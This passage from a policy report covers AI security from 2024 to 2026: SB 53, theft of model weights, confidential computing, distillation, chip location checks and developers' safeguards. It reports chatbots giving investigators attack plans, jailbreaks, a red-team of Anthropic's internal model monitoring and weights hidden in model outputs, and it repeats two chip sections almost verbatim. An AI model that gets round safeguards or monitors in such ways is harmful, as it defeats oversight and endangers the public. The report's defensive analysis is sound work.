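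Industry's influence is easiest to see in what happened after the report was finished. Edwards (2025), in *California’s newly signed AI law*, complained that SB 53 makes companies disclose their safety practices without requiring them to test anything, under a headline saying the law gave Big Tech "exactly what it wanted". The headline exaggerates, because although Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it and three more wanted further changes. Still, the committee attributes the weaker fines and the dropped audits to opponents' concerns.

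Some specialists work on several of these reports. Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, also helped write the 2026 international report, as did Casper. Bengio, Weinstock and Miles Brundage commented on the California draft. They were invited for their expertise, but the overlap makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies.

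### Severe risks and present harms

Critics also say that reports on catastrophes draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives this criticism some support, because it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues answer that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. The report still covers present misuse, with a section on fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent.

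SB 53 covers only very large harms, so it does not help a schoolgirl whose classmates make a fake nude of her. California has separate laws on other matters, such as watermarks in AI-generated media, which suggests that one law need not displace another. Experts may also rank a danger highly even if they think it unlikely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities as "low-probability but high-impact".

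The criticism is stronger for terrorism. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they had begun using AI years ago, and that the group has since made it part of combat and daily operations. It also reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, announced that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for attacks in a test, including bombings in American cities. The plans show that the safeguards failed, but they don't prove that the chatbots make attackers more capable than they would otherwise be.

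A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to hire terrorism experts and to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. SB 53 gives them little reason to do so, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert help with those weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's or user's control. If someone used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the law's threshold for deaths but fit none of those categories.

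## 2024–2026: protecting model weights from theft and copying

Vetting users and blocking harmful requests work only while the provider controls every copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise giving only to selected defenders. The contractors had access to that model for about two weeks, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

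A thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model.

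The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. LLaMA's weights did leak, but only after Meta had given copies to researchers. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public.

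### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also described five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last while keeping the measures of the levels below it.

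| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; a second login check; a log of who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tests by outside specialists |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies; staff use the weights through software that hampers copying; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
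| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones near the servers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage cut off from outside networks; armed guards; eight independent layers of defence |

From level 4 upwards, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. A strong defence in one place does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with a well-guarded data centre can still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a test server.

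The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, but opinions on the upper ones ranged from the view that level 3 would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers would have to change how they work under such a limit, because much of the popular software for finding faults in models needs full access to the weights.

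RAND offers its lists as guidance and provides no procedure for certifying a company. A developer that says it is at level 3 is therefore reporting its own judgement unless someone else has checked.

### Where developers stand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. These controls resemble RAND's level 3. In August 2026, Anthropic's defences were still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown flaws. The company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet keep such attackers out.

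The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some other developers had committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even level 2. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

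Outsiders have published little that would let anyone check these accounts. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models' activity inside the company. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise was useful but did not test how well Anthropic protects the weights. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect them, but the public version redacts the caveats on six of the controls and does not identify which six. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so.

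Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. An auditor could review the details in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

### Encrypting weights while a model runs

Encryption protects a stored file, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the server at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It shares an aim with the copy-proof chips imagined in 2018, but it relies on encryption and on checking the machine before it can read anything. A typical design works like this:

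1. The manufacturer builds a secret root key into each chip, which even the machine's owner should be unable to read. It also issues a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks the signature on the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on (secure boot). The machine also records a fingerprint of each program, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
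3. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to memory, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.
4. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The chip replies with a signed statement that contains this number, the chip's identity and the fingerprints of its software (attestation). Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old statement.
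5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved programs. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, locked so that only the protected part of that machine can open it.

If a bribed technician adds a line of code that sends the weights to an outside address, the program's fingerprint changes, the key server withholds the key, and the technician has only an encrypted file. But the key server will still release the key if the approved program contains a mistake that lets the weights out. RAND therefore wants auditors to check the code and wants the program to output nothing except the model's answers.

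RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for routine use and did not protect against physical attack. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated some confidential computing hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could use it to make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the key server would then release the decryption key.

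A valid attestation is therefore only as trustworthy as the chip's physical protection. In a developer's own guarded data centre, confidential computing can still stop remote hackers and most employees. It gives much less assurance when the developer sends weights to a customer's premises, or to a country whose government could enter the building. The developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, as Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018.

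For level 5, RAND proposes a sealed, tamper-resistant device that holds the weights themselves and has no function for sending them out. RAND knew of no existing example. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes stronger hardware for places where confidential computing is not secure enough, such as sensitive national security sites.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A stolen password fits in a text message, but the weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte or more. If a company limits how fast data can leave its servers, a thief needs a long time to copy them:

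copying time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Copying the weights of a hypothetical 1-terabyte model (a trillion bytes) at a limit of 1 megabyte (a million bytes) per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. In that time, the security team can notice the traffic and cut the connection. The limit has to cover all the servers together, because if ten servers each leaked a different tenth of the weights at that rate, the thief would finish in about 28 hours.

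A thief may not need the whole file either. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink a model stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. In some designs, part of the model might be enough for a dangerous ability. The table compares the limit in the example with a much stricter one that RAND suggests for a server where researchers run their own code.

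| What the thief copies | At 1 megabyte per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole model, 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 285 years |
| The model rounded to 4 bits, 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 71 years |
| A quarter of the rounded model, 62.5 gigabytes | 17 hours | 18 years |

RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

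The stricter limit would suit a research server but not one that answers millions of customers. An attacker who controls a customer-facing server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an attacker could steal a terabyte this way in about a day.

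One defence against hiding stolen weights in a model's answers uses the fact that the model's choice of words is only partly random. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, so a second, trusted server given the same starting value and question should produce almost the same answer. Hidden data would show up as differences. Machines round numbers slightly differently, which leaves an attacker some room, but in a test on a model with 30 billion parameters the method cut the amount that could leak undetected to less than 0.5 per cent. The theft would then take more than 200 days. Open-weight models might catch up in that time, since they trail closed ones by about two to eight months. The check does not help if the model reveals its weights in the normal course of answering.

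RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits in 2025 and said that the work had also taught it how data flowed out of its systems. But a limit only gives defenders time to notice the copying, and the thief in the example gets the whole model if nobody notices for 11.6 days.

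A limit also does not protect what employees know about building a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a person can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation.

### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

Distillation gets around all these defences because it needs only the model's answers, which the provider sells. A company asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, as the Stanford team did when it fine-tuned LLaMA in 2023. The copy gains only some of the original's ability, but its owner can run it without the provider's misuse classifiers or publish its weights.

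In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling other providers' models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. They allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared subscriptions among teams of developers and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to using it to extract restricted capabilities in breach of the providers' terms.

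The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong dates. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems make the document less reliable as a record of who copied what, but they do not refute the broader accusation.

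Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The volume of copied text does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without it. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers. Anthropic has run a smaller test of this kind by training base models on transcripts from its own service. Its defences against distillation clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Training on transcripts can therefore improve a model's hacking ability, but the test does not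 show how much of Kimi K3's or GLM-5.3's ability came from such training. Stopping distillation could put open models considerably further behind if it is the main source of their ability, but would have less effect if it is one of several.

### What providers do about distillation, and what it costs users

The three agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. One warning sign is a new account that immediately uses as much as it can, but an honest start-up may do the same on the day it launches a product. The start-up can complain or switch providers if its requests are refused, but if the provider secretly worsens its answers, it may unknowingly build them into its product.

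Anthropic also hides part of what its models write. Since Claude Opus 4, it has by default shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be useful for training a rival model. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the notes the model writes between tool calls. As a result, honest programmers lose detail that could help them work out why the model made a mistake. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust".

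Hidden reasoning can also leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

Blocking every distiller is difficult. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the model trained on them. If a distiller tried to collect a hypothetical 2 million transcripts and the provider blocked 99 per cent, the distiller would still get 20,000. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes distillation and anonymous use harder.

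## 2024–2026: chips that report their location or limit their use

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs computers to run them, and a company that distils a rival's model needs computers to train the copy. Frontier models run on specialised AI chips, and only a handful of companies design or make the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chips are also easier to count than models because each chip has a serial number and can only be in one place, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them.

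*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Unlike uranium, a chip can be built to check its surroundings or lock itself when someone tampers with it. The 2018 report on malicious use had already outlined chips that record or restrict their own use. Most of the newer proposals have the narrower aim of enforcing the limits the United States has placed since 2022 on exports of its best AI chips to China.

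These mechanisms mainly affect governments and large developers, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. They hardly affect a lone criminal who uses a model someone else has trained. The fraudsters and hackers who misused Claude needed no AI chips of their own, and some open-weight models run on a laptop. Even a state may need few chips for some kinds of misuse, such as writing files on dissidents. Chip controls could still affect criminals indirectly by delaying the foreign open-weight models they would otherwise download.

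A government that cannot import chips may rent them in another country or make its own. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical proposal, leaves both problems to other measures.

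## 2024–2026: chips that report their location or limit their use

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs computers to run them, and a company that distils a rival's model needs computers to train the copy. Frontier models run on specialised AI chips, and only a handful of companies design or make the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chips are also easier to count than models, because each chip has a serial number and can only be in one place, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

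*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Unlike uranium, a chip can be built to check its surroundings or to lock itself when someone tampers with it. The 2018 report on malicious use had already sketched chips that record or restrict their own use. Most of the newer proposals have the narrower aim of enforcing US limits, in place since 2022, on exports of the country's best AI chips to China.

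These mechanisms mainly affect governments and large developers, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. They do little to stop criminals who use models that others have trained. The fraudsters and hackers who misused Claude needed no AI chips of their own, and some open-weight models run on a laptop. Even a state may need few chips for some kinds of misuse, such as writing files on dissidents. Chip controls could still affect criminals indirectly, by delaying the foreign open-weight models they would otherwise download.

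A government that cannot import chips may rent them in another country or make its own. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical proposal, leaves both problems to other measures. In December 2026, Congress was considering one such measure, a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

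### Licences, fixed sets and supervising processors

In January 2024 RAND described two ways to limit what a chip can do after its sale. The first is an offline licence, which lets a chip work for a limited time or amount of computing. The second is a fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with one another. A small set can run many models, but its owner could not join hundreds of sets into a supercomputer for large training runs, which require chips to exchange data constantly.

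*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) explains how a manufacturer could add offline licences to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip would stop working unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. It would need three fairly common security features:

- a check that the firmware is genuine, so that the owner cannot install a version without the lock
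- protection against going back to older firmware that never had the lock
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that the owner cannot use a licence twice.

If licences lasted three months, a smuggled chip would stop working within three months, because the regulator would refuse to issue another licence. The owner can load a licence by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. An attacker with the chip might still break the lock, but this could take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

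That month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also published a report on governing chips. The report discussed operating licences and proposed using the speed of light to check where a chip is.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip and could enforce rules set by its firmware. For example, it could certify, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, so rival governments could check each other's promises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes such devices as conceptual, and recommends pursuing offline licences and fixed sets in the meantime.

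*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a chip could report its location to an authority and leave the response to officials, or it could limit its own operation in a forbidden place. One chip could do both, but legislators have concentrated on reporting.

### How many chips smugglers move

In the most quoted estimate, CNAS calculated that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled chips into China in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the model's assumptions. Even the low end would matter, since DeepSeek has said that it owns 10,000 Nvidia chips and others estimate that it has about 50,000. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that smuggled chips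 made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity to train AI models.

Investigations give firmer evidence about individual routes. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company typically legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes that were still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities.

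Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. According to PBS News, he told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown.

A 2026 criminal case shows why inspectors need to do more than count servers. US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the alleged conspirators filled a data centre with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during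 the inspection. Inspectors could have caught the dummies by switching them on and trying to read the chips' identities electronically.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. A tracker can follow a box in transit, but not the chips after someone unpacks them.

### Timing a signed reply

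Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate these chips. The signals often fail to get through a data centre's walls, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which shares its title with the unsigned proposal, recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, as in attestation.
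2. The server checks the signature and notes the time taken.
3. It repeats the test, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply, because ordinary internet congestion can slow the others.

No signal travels faster than light, so the fastest reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip cannot be there. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km in a millisecond, which would lower the limit to 800 km, but only if a cheat has no connection faster than fibre.

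| Fastest reply to Singapore | Limit at the speed of light | Limit at fibre speed | Can the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 8 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 800 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if its signal travels faster than in fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through Stockholm twice and Munich once, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km.

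Chips that are where they should be can therefore fail the strict version of the test. Based on a moderate number of experiments with real internet delays, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. One remedy is to put servers close to the data centres that hold the chips. Another is to use several servers, each of which narrows the chip's location to a circle around that server, and look for the chip where the circles overlap. The unsigned proposal cites a study that used 80 servers to locate machines in Europe to within 100 km. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always enough to tell which side of a nearby border it is on.

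### Delays, relays and stolen keys

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's replies. The delay cannot make the chip look closer to the Singapore server, so it does not help the chip pass a test with a strict time limit, but it can mislead a system that estimates location from several servers. In one experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

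A smuggler could also put a relay in Singapore that forwards the server's messages to a chip in Shenzhen. The relay cannot sign them, so each message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes over 17 milliseconds at the speed of light.

A private fibre line is more useful for cheating because it avoids detours and congestion. If the regulator allows 40 milliseconds so that chips in permitted locations can pass over ordinary connections, a chip in Shenzhen could reply over a direct line in about 26 milliseconds and pass too. IAPS estimated that a private line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with a large data centre could afford. No private line can beat a limit based on the speed of light, but more chips in permitted locations would fail it.

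Stealing the key defeats the test, because any computer in Singapore could then answer as if it were the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract keys. They propose recognising a chip by small quirks of its hardware, and their method correctly identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests.

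The system also cannot locate a chip that is in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet. A regulator could treat a missing report as suspicious, but some honest operators keep their data centres offline for security, and the regulator would have to inspect those sites instead.

The value of the test depends on what happens after a chip fails it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips have gone to China, and that all of those fail the test, along with 5 per cent of the other 99,000. The system would flag 5,950 chips, about one in six of them in China, which is a good list for inspectors with little time. But if failing chips switched themselves off, the test would also disable 4,950 chips that belonged to honest customers.

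### What the H100 demonstrations established

Developers have demonstrated basic versions of the test on Nvidia's H100 chips. One demonstration used servers rented from Google, according to Transformer, so a server network would not necessarily need new buildings or equipment. The trials showed that existing chips can sign a message while a server times the reply. They did not test whether the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler or work reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips.

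In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Because installation is optional, smugglers would not install it.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a server network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They rate the method's effectiveness as high. CSET, however, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It still considers timed replies, backed by physical inspections, the best available option, because they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET would have an independent organisation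 run the servers, since a chip company has little reason to expose its own customers.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country. The method needs no new firmware, but embassy staff would have to store the chips and recognise fakes.

### The Chip Security Act

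Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on 9 May 2025. Six days later Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*. The requirements became looser over the next ten months:

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exporters would need |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Chips fitted with a mechanism that verifies their location |
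| Revised draft, July 2025 | One year | Location checks by timed replies, site audits, certified counts or another reliable method |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism to verify, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chips |

Rehman (2026) quotes the committee text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and complains that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date can prepare, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

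The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, and Avellar and Grunewald also call the approval unanimous. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both could be true if the committee held a voice vote and then a recorded one.

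The bill gained support late in 2026. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had helped smuggle chips to China, which the company denied. Legislators also questioned Huang about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied this accusation. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

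House leaders released the final defence bill, which included the Chip Security Act, on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. For at least 18 months, the package would also block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line.

The Commerce Department has also tightened conventional export controls. In November it restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). These rules, too, depend on knowing where chips go after they are sold.

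### Feasibility, kill switches and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's own tool support Foster on basic feasibility. The association's claim that the requirements are untested is stronger, because nobody has run a compulsory system against people trying to cheat it.

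Critics also fear that a required mechanism would create a new way to attack chips. They compare it to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have let officials read encrypted messages. Supporters answer that a timed reply reveals only a chip's rough location, not its data or the work it is doing. This answers the comparison, but any added firmware can contain mistakes. The bill's original text required a study of whether further mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

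The privacy argument is also limited to the reply itself, which reveals little. The bill as introduced would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A foreign company might object to that record even if nobody could see the company's data.

The sharpest dispute is over kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia said that they contained no kill switches or backdoors and that both were bad ideas. CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It cites a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

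That clause is weaker than a ban. In the U.S. House draft of July 2025, it says only that the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require such mechanisms. It does not forbid Nvidia from building one or prevent a later law from requiring one. The bill as introduced had no such clause and ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

Nvidia's worry about what tracking might lead to therefore has some basis. The unsigned proposal suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure, and IAPS discusses locking chips by region. But disabling a chip would take a separate legal decision and a separate mechanism, because a server that can only time replies cannot turn a chip off.

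Nvidia fears losing sales to Huawei and other Chinese companies because foreign customers may distrust tracked chips. Supporters of tracking expect sales to rise in some countries, because Washington might approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. Neither side has measured how many buyers Nvidia would lose or how many sales it would gain. When Transformer compared them in 2025, Huawei's chips were still far behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity, so many buyers had no equal alternative. That protection for Nvidia will shrink if Chinese chips improve.

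## 2025–2026: companies hold models back and vet who may use them

Chip controls affect who can train or run a model, but a company with a model on its servers must still decide who may use it. Until 2025 the leading developers mostly sold each new model to anyone who opened an account, under one set of safeguards. They then added stricter safeguards against particular dangers, and in 2026 they withheld the models that were best at hacking from the public, at least for a time.

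### Capability thresholds

The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) set out the company's first capability thresholds, which commit it to stronger safeguards if its models reach them. OpenAI published its own thresholds that December.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal.

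The companies judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

That February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training any model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Since then, whether Anthropic pauses has depended more on its judgement at the time than on a preset rule.

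### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company could not show to be well below it. Doubt about biological uplift was therefore enough to require them for Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them. It kept the option of relaxing them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

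Anthropic meant the new safeguards against misuse only to stop the model from giving long, connected help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. The safeguards also did not cover other kinds of misuse, such as the hacking by the espionage group that used Claude Code that September.

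Anthropic's main addition was misuse classifiers, trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about these weapons. It expected people to keep finding ways around them and worried most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably make a model answer a series of forbidden questions. It offered rewards to outsiders who found one, and planned to respond by generating many similar attacks and training a new classifier on them.

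### How well the layers hold

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, describes five safeguards that developers use: filtering training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, controlling who has access, and testing models before release.

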